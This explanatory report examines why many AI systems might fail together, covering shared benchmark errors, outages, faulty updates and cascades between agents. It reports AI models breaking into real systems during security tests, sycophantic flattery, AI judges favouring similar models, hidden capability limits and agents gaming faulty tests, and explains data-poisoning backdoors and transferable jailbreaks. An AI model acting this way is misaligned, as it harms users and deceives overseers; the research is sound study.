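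A small example shows how this can backfire. Suppose there are three candidates and only one is good. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third.

- If both firms use humans, one of them hires the good candidate 81.25% of the time, so each firm has a chance of about 41%.
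- If one firm switches to the algorithm, its own chance rises to 47.5% and its rival's falls to 37.5%.
- The rival then does better by switching too. Both firms now use the algorithm, and each has a chance of 40%.

Each firm made a sensible choice, yet both ended up slightly worse off than before. When the algorithm wrongly ranks a poor candidate first, the second firm has to rely on the same flawed list, whereas a separate evaluator would have given it another chance to find the good one. The best arrangement in this example, with one firm using a human and the other using the algorithm, finds the good candidate 85% of the time.

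Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that produces this result, however good the human evaluators are. Not every more accurate algorithm does, though. In the example, one that ranked the good candidate first more than 62.5% of the time would leave both firms better off than two human evaluators would. The effect also depends on the firms competing for the same people, so two hospitals that use the same model to summarise their own patients' notes do not affect each other in this way.

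The size of the loss is also limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is still at least half of the best possible total. They call this reassuring, although a loss close to half would still be large. The guarantee also requires that the advice be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. The loss can be unlimited if there is no limit on how far the advice can violate this condition.

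Applying to several employers gives a person some redundancy, since one employer may see merit that another missed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that every employer's model wrongly rejects the same person. If the mistake comes from randomness in training, developers can sometimes reduce that risk by training several models separately on the same data. But if the data include nobody like the applicant, all the models may make the same mistake, and developers will need new data to correct it.

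## Do today's AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong, and often in the same way. Researchers have found this on exam questions, programming problems and forecasts, but they disagree about the reason. The models may share defects, perhaps because they learned from much the same text, or some questions may be hard enough that any two models would tend to miss them.

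### Comparing agreement with chance

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Counting how often two models agree would exaggerate their shared weaknesses, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If each answers only half the questions correctly, that figure falls to 50%.

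Researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. A common formula, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) develop further in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score is 0 for two models that match only as often as expected from their accuracies, and 1 for two that always match. If the two 90% models are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, they score 0.5. For equally accurate models, the score equals the error correlation ρ.

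Goel and colleagues use a stricter version called CAPA. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives each option as well as its final choice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two quantities that such scores combine. One is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, which matters most when one system is the backup for another. The other is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which matters when systems vote or check each other's work, because identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

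Chance-adjusted scores can still mislead, because the formula assumes that a model is equally likely to err on every question. Suppose that two models always get the easy half of a test right, and that each has an independent 50% chance of getting any question in the other half right. Each scores 75% overall. The formula predicts that two models with that accuracy will match on 62.5% of questions, but these two match on 75%. This gives a score of 0.33, only because the same questions are hard for both models.

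### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

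Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some questions are harder. Their comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. On Hugging Face, pairs from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared basic design added about 8 points. Accuracy also mattered after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added only 2 points.

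Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models are more alike. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Chance-adjusted similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. This does not show how much difficulty contributes to similarity in general.

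Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that Goel and colleagues also used. All 37 got the same 160 of its more than 12,000 questions wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, all but one did. The paper traces some of this agreement to flaws in the test. As models improve, such flaws presumably account for a growing share of their apparent errors, and accurate models ought to agree on the flawed questions.

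### AI judges and AI recruiters

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, partly because those models also tended to be more accurate. A clear preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

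One judge model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a model in Meta's Llama family. But the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct to the Qwen model's 41%.

An AI model that judges other models' answers can miss a mistake it would have made itself. On the leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

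They also simulated a job market in which 20 models rated real CVs against real job descriptions. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure may overstate the harm. In a related simulation, the newest models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but the newest models still matched employers with the best candidates most often because they were more accurate.

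### Programs, forecasts and trades

Models also make the same mistakes when they write software. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs to solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared which further tests the rest failed. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would have if each program's failures fell at random among the tests. On extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allows, 72% did.

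Letting five programs vote raised the average chance of passing every test from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and that share fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and rewording the instructions hardly helped. Even the best pair of models (97%) did worse than its stronger member alone (98%).

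Nogueira and colleagues also found that strong models failed in less similar ways than weak ones, which seems to contradict the leaderboard studies. When they inspected about 650 faulty programs, they found that weak models shared simple mistakes that the strongest models avoided, such as using a method too slow to finish in time. This may explain the difference. The studies also measure different things, since two strong models may rarely fail the same tests but still pick the same tempting answer when both get an exam question wrong. However, the test results may understate how much the programs had in common. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistaken idea.

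Spiro's correlation of 0.77 in forecasting comes from 568 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, but excluding 154 questions whose answers they had probably seen barely changed the correlation. Spiro compares this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

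This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Spiro also defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Unpredictable events therefore have the same effect here as hard questions do in a benchmark. But unpredictability does not explain why all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

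*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested seven models as traders in 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how closely the rest correlated between models. Besides the effect of capability already described, they tested whether sharing a developer affected the correlation and found no significant effect. But with only seven models, the test could easily have missed one.

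The paper also reports a separate simulation in which AI traders bought and sold one asset alongside traders who acted at random. With neutral market commentary, the AI traders kept the price closer to its true value than random trading did. The researchers then gave every AI trader false comments that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, with instructions to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its level in a market of random traders. This is good evidence of the damage a shared false input can do, but not that models from different developers err together, because each simulated market used copies of a single model.

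### How much of this is difficulty?

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, analysed the benchmark results of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median chance-adjusted agreement between pairs was 0.498, which looks like strong evidence of a monoculture. Zinner then allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a simple version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is:

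σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results removes the agreement due to ability and difficulty. The median correlation of what was left was −0.018, practically zero.

Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions for this comparison, so Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to a panel of ten models. After the same kind of adjustment, a small dependence between models from different developers remained, at 0.068 with a plausible range of 0.039 to 0.093. Even that could matter in a large population, because if 0.068 is read as a value of ρ, any number of deployments would vary like fewer than 15 independent ones.

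In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. Once the baseline included difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues also showed why this does not settle the matter. The method has no independent measure of how hard each question is, so it infers difficulty from how many models get the question wrong. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the method classifies the question as hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to err independently, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models.

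They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Whether agreement is excessive therefore depends partly on what the researcher treats as normal. They concluded that some monoculture exists in the Hugging Face data, because the models fell into two clusters that matched their origins better than their skills in particular subjects. They could not tell whether it exists in the Helm data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark results often differ from the human test results for which researchers developed these methods.

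Both sets of results can be right. Models fail on the same questions much more often than chance predicts, and difficulty can account for most of the overlap. It is less clear why the questions are difficult. Some would be hard for anyone. Ron and colleagues, for example, traced most of their coding agents' errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Other questions may be hard only for models trained on much the same text.

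To distinguish the two, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models, such as how often people answer correctly. If models fail together on questions that people find easy, they probably share a weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a related test for AI checkers, which compares how often a checker misses flaws in one model's code with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. If both sets of flaws are equally hard to find, a higher miss rate on the model's own flaws would suggest that the checker and the model share a blind spot.

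A joint failure can do harm even when the models fail only because the task is hard. If a thousand AI fraud checkers all miss a new swindle because it is hard to spot, the victims still lose their money in the same period. But the reason for the failure affects whether a fallback will work. A human clerk is more likely to catch a swindle that is hard only for language models than one that is hard for everyone.

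### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often every model fails at once, so researchers have to measure that rate directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs had predicted 2.3%.

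Seventeen problems is a small number, and the excess would largely disappear if the answer key or the grading was wrong for about nine of them. Chen had already regraded the answers after finding a grading fault that made a model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. *CO · FAILURE*, Chen's project page, describes shared blind spots as rare among today's leading models when the answers are graded correctly.

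Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share, because when many models guess among a few options, one of them will often be right by luck. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer choices, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

AI models may be more likely to all fail on the same task when they receive the same faulty input, even if their average failure rate hardly changes. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, gave eight AI services tasks that contained a planted error. In one condition all eight received the same version of the error, and in the other each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. On average, the services failed to repair the error at almost the same rate in both conditions (59.9% and 59.2%). But all eight failed on 117 of 1,677 tasks when they received the same version, compared with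 77 when the versions were drawn separately. The study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Benchmarks mostly record answers, but AI agents also take actions. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also reported incidents, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September.

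Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, supports two explanations, a flawed test and misaligned behaviour. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so they could do real harm while having reason to think their actions were harmless. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

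For Claude, then, the set-up and the models' own tendencies both seem to have contributed. Drawing a conclusion about all the developers is harder, because similar break-ins can have different causes. Models with little else in common might all fail a test that presents a real network as a simulation, simply because the test is hard. Researchers could learn more by giving models from several developers the same test and counting how many stop when they find evidence that the target is real. Lists of incidents cannot provide that count because they leave out the models that stopped.

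The disclosures came close together, but the break-ins may not have. The break-ins are some evidence that models from different developers can fail in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they would fail at the same time.

### Chatbots, drones and warning systems

None of these studies measures how correlated the errors of a chatbot, a drone's vision program and a missile-warning system are. Benchmarks cannot easily measure this, because they compare systems on the same questions. A vision program cannot summarise a contract, and a chatbot may have no access to radar data.

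Researchers could instead record when each system fails and count how often the failures coincide, but this would take a long time. If two systems each fail independently on one day in 100, they will both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. Even if joint failures were ten times as common, researchers would see only about one every three years. They would also need failure records that armed forces have little reason to publish.

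Evidence is missing even for AI systems that work on the same software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that nobody has directly measured whether the systems that write, defend and attack a program fail together across all three roles. A high correlation between two chatbots' errors on exam questions is a poor guide to the correlation between either chatbot's errors and a drone's, because the drone's AI may have nothing in common with theirs.

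## What single cause could make many AI systems fail at once?

A single event could disable or mislead both a chatbot and a drone in the same week, even though the two may make quite different mistakes in normal use. Five kinds of event could do this: a loss of service, a faulty update, a flaw from training, an attack that works on many models, and a situation unlike anything the systems learned from. A loss of service makes systems stop, but the other causes can also leave them running but giving wrong results, which people are slower to notice.

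### Loss of service

Most AI products send each request over the internet to a supplier's model, so they stop working if the supplier withdraws the model or the connection fails. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three suppliers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on.

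A government can cut off a model that has no technical fault. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

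The episode is strong evidence that one decision can take a model away from every user almost immediately, but weak evidence about how much harm that would do. Anthropic had released both models only three days earlier, so few organisations can have come to depend on them. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to what they had used the week before. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would show more about the harm. All three of the largest suppliers are American, so the US government could in principle cut off most of the market, though the June order covered only two models.

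A single technical fault can disrupt rival AI suppliers at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which helps deliver about 20% of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. The outage lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A business that kept one as a backup for the other might have lost access to both.

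A month earlier, a fault in Amazon's cloud had caused the most disruptive internet outage of the year. The technology company Ookla counted more than 17 million user reports worldwide, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). An early tally in Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World* covered more than 2,500 companies, including Snapchat, the broker Robinhood and McDonald's.

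*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains the cause. AWS runs three separate copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of a widely used database, so that one copy can carry on if another breaks down. On the night of 19 October, one copy fell far behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address. The software could not repair the failure that this safeguard had caused, and engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours. By then so much work had piled up that the system managing Amazon's servers could not finish its tasks before they expired, and full recovery took another twelve hours.

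Amazon divides its cloud into regions to contain such failures, and this one mostly stayed in northern Virginia. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers who had copies of their data in another region could use them. But regions can depend on each other in ways that are hard to find before an outage. Some users of an Amazon data-analysis service lost access in every region for about an hour and a half because a defect made the service check their logins in Virginia.

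A failure of this kind would mainly affect users of public services. It would probably not affect model copies on classified networks or drones that carry their own models.

### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protective software, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the crashes crippled systems in hospitals, banks and airports worldwide, according to the German broadcaster DW. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed again each time they started and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the machines were back after six days and about 99% after ten.

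Many hospitals, banks and airports had given the same company permission to change their computers at any time. Suppliers of AI models have similar power over some of their customers. They usually release a new model under a new name and keep the old one running for a while, so businesses can test the new model before they switch. But when a supplier retires the old model, every business still using it has to switch in the same period. Users of consumer chatbots have less choice, because the supplier can change the model without changing the product's name.

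OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, more agreeable. Many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. OpenAI later said the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The trial did not expose this fault, which many users at first enjoyed, whereas a small trial of CrowdStrike's file would have exposed the problem within minutes by crashing the test machines.

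Suppliers also change the filters around a model. Fable 5 came back in July with a new filter. Anthropic says it stops the method Amazon reported in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine programming. This side effect was mild, because the system tells users when it blocks a request and passes the request to an older model, but it reached every Fable 5 user at once. A business that insists on a fixed version of a model is still exposed to such a change if the supplier can alter the filter separately.

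A faulty AI update should usually be quicker to reverse than CrowdStrike's was. Most models run on the supplier's own servers, so the supplier can restore the old version for everyone without touching customers' machines. But someone has to separately update copies on drones, private machines and classified networks.

### Flaws that enter during training

Attackers can plant a flaw in a model by adding misleading examples to its training data, which is known as *data poisoning*. They often aim to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as a name. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because they are unlikely to include the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that about 250 poisoned documents could create a backdoor in models of very different sizes,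 however much clean data was in the training set.

Clarke and colleagues showed that adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. They told a small language model from the Qwen family to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the numbers, so the lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists, made for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

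Their explanation is that the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training can link German to the task. The copy then shows nothing odd in conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The ordinary lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the only thing that can account for the difference. A simple formula describes this:

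L = 1 / [1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)]

L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, for clean examples unlike the poisoned ones, to 1, for examples that match them except for the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. They treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis because it cannot explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean ones.

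The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed cheating on simple tasks, under an instruction that mentioned only passing the marking script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the training data also included clean examples, the rate under that instruction was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, it rarely rose above its level before training. A developer who tested the suspicious examples by training a model on them alone would have found them almost harmless.

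Clarke and colleagues got these results by *fine-tuning* (further training a finished model) two small language models and a program that reads handwritten digits. They did not test large models or training from scratch. They made the poisoned data themselves, so the study does not show how easily an outsider could get such data into a commercial model's training data.

If someone did plant a backdoor in a base model, every copy would contain it, including those on classified networks and private machines. An attacker could activate many copies together by getting the trigger into all their inputs, though this would be hard to do for a system that reads only radar signals. Suppliers also replace their models often, which limits how long a flaw lasts, unless they train the next model on the same data.

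Flaws can also pass from one model to another through distillation. Earlier research found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text contains no visible sign of it, as with the German numbers, but only if both started as the same base model. Other weaknesses seem to cross between model families. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to get past the safeguards of every model in a group. They trained two groups of models on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and then on that of Claude Opus 4.6. One group had eight models from five developers, and the other had six models, five of them Qwen.

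| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1's output | After further training on Opus 4.6's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

A group of models can become easier to break simply because each model becomes weaker. To check this, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues followed ten small models through training on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model's resistance fell by about 5% on average, but the number of attacks needed to break most of the group fell by 15%, so individual weakness explains only part of the change. The extra training itself may explain some of the rest, because it might weaken safeguards in similar ways regardless of which model wrote the data.

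Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is common. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, and enthusiasts have trained models from five developers on text they attribute to Claude. Customers who choose models with different names may therefore get some of the same weaknesses.

### Attacks that work on many models

Researchers reported in 2014 that an input designed to fool one model often fools others. Later studies found the same for language models trained to refuse harmful requests.

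Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured how far attacks carry over from one model to another. Breaking all eight models would take eight attacks if each attack worked on only one model, and one if a single attack worked on all of them. Before the extra training, the average was 5.4, so attackers could reuse some of their work but had no single attack that broke every model. The tests also gave attackers an advantage by letting them examine the models' inner workings, which is possible with openly published models but not with ChatGPT or Claude, unless someone steals those models.

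Commercial suppliers worry most about a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic, government bodies and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable 5 and had found none by the end of June 2026, though Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible. "Universal" means that the method works for many requests to one model. A joint failure across suppliers would require a method that also works on many models, and success against one supplier's safeguards doesn't prove that a method will work on others.

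An attack can target software that many deployments share instead of the model itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customers' records. Nearly all agents also connect to outside tools through common standards such as the Model Context Protocol, so a flaw in one of these standards could affect agents regardless of their base model. Security researchers, not criminals, have found most of the known flaws of this kind.

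Attackers can choose when to strike, so simultaneous failure is more likely than if each system met a misleading input by chance. But a method used everywhere is easier to discover. Most criminals would also rather exploit such a method quietly than use it on everyone at once, although a state at war might decide otherwise. Once a method is discovered, a supplier can block it for all the customers on its own servers, and Anthropic has promised to start doing so as soon as it confirms a severe case. Nobody can do this for copies on private machines.

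### Situations unlike the training data

A war or a disaster can change the data that many AI systems receive, all within the same few days. After a large earthquake, for example, programs that route ambulances, assess insurance claims and read satellite images would all receive data unlike most of what they were trained on. They could fail together even if they shared no model, supplier or software. This cause can therefore affect a wider range of systems than the others, including drones and missile-warning systems.

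The evidence for this cause is also the weakest, because no war or disaster is known to have made many of today's AI systems fail together. The covid-19 pandemic was a mild example with older technology. In the spring of 2020, shopping habits changed within weeks, and forecasting models trained on data from earlier years became inaccurate at many companies around the same time.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents can fail unpredictably on unfamiliar tasks, and that agents built on similar models can be vulnerable to the same scenarios. Their report is a guide for organisations and does not measure how often this happens.

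An AI system's performance in ordinary conditions is a poor guide to its performance in a crisis. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading models as "jagged" because in early 2026 these models could answer expert science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Testing for a crisis is also difficult, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. An organisation can introduce a system in stages, but a trial of a few months will probably not include a rare crisis such as an earthquake.

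Three things limit this danger. Large language models have been trained on accounts of many past wars and disasters, so they may work better in a new one than a program trained only on last year's sales. An event that gives one system unfamiliar inputs may also leave another system's inputs much the same, since an earthquake hardly affects the drafting of contracts. Finally, people know when a war has begun, so they have a reason to distrust the systems, which they would not have after a hidden change to a model.

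### Why wrong answers are harder to notice

When a system stops, its users get an error message or no answer and can switch to the fallback, but a wrong answer may look exactly like a right one. The same fault can cause both kinds of failure. According to The Day After AI's *Cloudflare Outage*, the faulty file that caused the outage made Cloudflare's newer software return errors. The older software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero on a test for automated traffic, so it misclassified much of the traffic.

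Automatic safeguards often check only whether a program responds, not whether the response is correct. During the October outage, Amazon's customer support website switched to another region as designed. It was also designed to keep working if the program that supplied account details didn't respond. But that program gave wrong responses, and the website locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. Later that day, automatic health checks repeatedly took working equipment out of service because the checks themselves were failing.

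A supplier can also make a model less useful without any visible sign. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic wrote in its documentation that the model would limit its effectiveness on some requests about developing advanced AI without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and agreed to make these limits visible (Willison, 2026). The policy applied only to a narrow group of requests, but a user who got a poor answer could not have told whether the limits or an ordinary failure had caused it.

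To notice a wrong answer, someone has to know the right one, check a sample or compare the answer with one from another source. Comparison works badly if the other source is a model that makes the same mistake. Checking samples works but can be slow. If an update doubled the error rate of a note-taking assistant from 1% to 2%, a clinic that checked 50 notes a week would expect to find about ten errors in ten weeks instead of five, and it might need months to be sure that anything had changed. If 1,000 such clinics pooled their results, they would find about 1,000 errors in the first week after the update, up from about 500 a week before it.

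Each clinic would find the fault very hard to spot on its own, though it would be obvious in the pooled figures. The supplier is better placed to see the whole pattern, but it may not learn which notes were wrong unless the clinics report them.

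## How could failure spread from one AI system to another?

In a cascade, one system's faulty output becomes the next system's input and causes that system to fail too. Reid and colleagues give the example of an office where one AI agent registers new employees, a second gives them access to computer systems and a third sets up their pay. If the first agent recorded a new cleaner as the finance director, the second might give the cleaner access to the company's accounts and the third might pay the cleaner a director's salary. Both would have done their jobs correctly, but using a false record. The error would stop spreading once an agent or a person noticed the odd record and corrected it.

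### When a cascade grows and when it dies out

A cascade tends to grow if each failing system makes more than one other system fail on average, and it dies out if the average is below one. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, borrow a formula for this average from the study of epidemics:

R = d × q

Here d is the number of systems that receive a failing system's output before someone corrects or isolates it, and q is the chance that a recipient acts on the output and fails too.

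Suppose each failing system sends its output to four others, and each recipient has a 20% chance of failing as a result. Each failure then causes an average of 0.8 further failures (R = 0.8), so the cascade tends to shrink at each step. When R is below one, the average total number of failures, including the first, is 1/(1 − R), which is five in this example. If the chance of failing rises to 24%, R rises to 0.96 and the average total to 25. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that create further agents.

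At 30%, R is 1.2, so the average number of new failures grows by a fifth at each step and reaches about 38 at the twentieth. About 60% of such cascades still die out by chance, usually early on. The other 40% keep growing until they run out of systems to affect or someone intervenes. An engineer who tested one system at a time might see little difference between a 24% chance of passing on an error, which keeps cascades small, and a 30% chance, which lets some of them keep growing.

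The spread of failure also depends on how systems are connected. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread through teams of language models. Its measure of risk rises with how likely systems are to pass on an error and how connected the team is, and falls with how quickly errors are corrected. The paper measures connectedness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which systems exchange messages. For 101 systems in a ring, each with two neighbours, this number is 2. If one system is instead a hub and the other 100 are linked only to it, the number is 10, although the average system still has about two connections. In the paper's experiments, errors also quickly reached most of a team that had a hub.

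*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in 2025, predicts that AI will make networks larger, faster and denser. A failing system can reach more others in a denser network because it has more connections, and in a faster one because the failure can spread further before anyone reacts. The report also warns that connections can change without anyone planning it, for example if a developer's update links a vast number of applications or cuts them off. Each system might still work as intended when tested alone.

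One of the report's own experiments shows how errors can build up along a chain. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The experiment shows that information gets lost in a chain of AI systems, but it does not measure how many falsehoods today's models would add, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and a humorous rewrite may leave out facts without adding false ones.

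### Agents that copy cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much more detailed evidence. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents ran on six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but about four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

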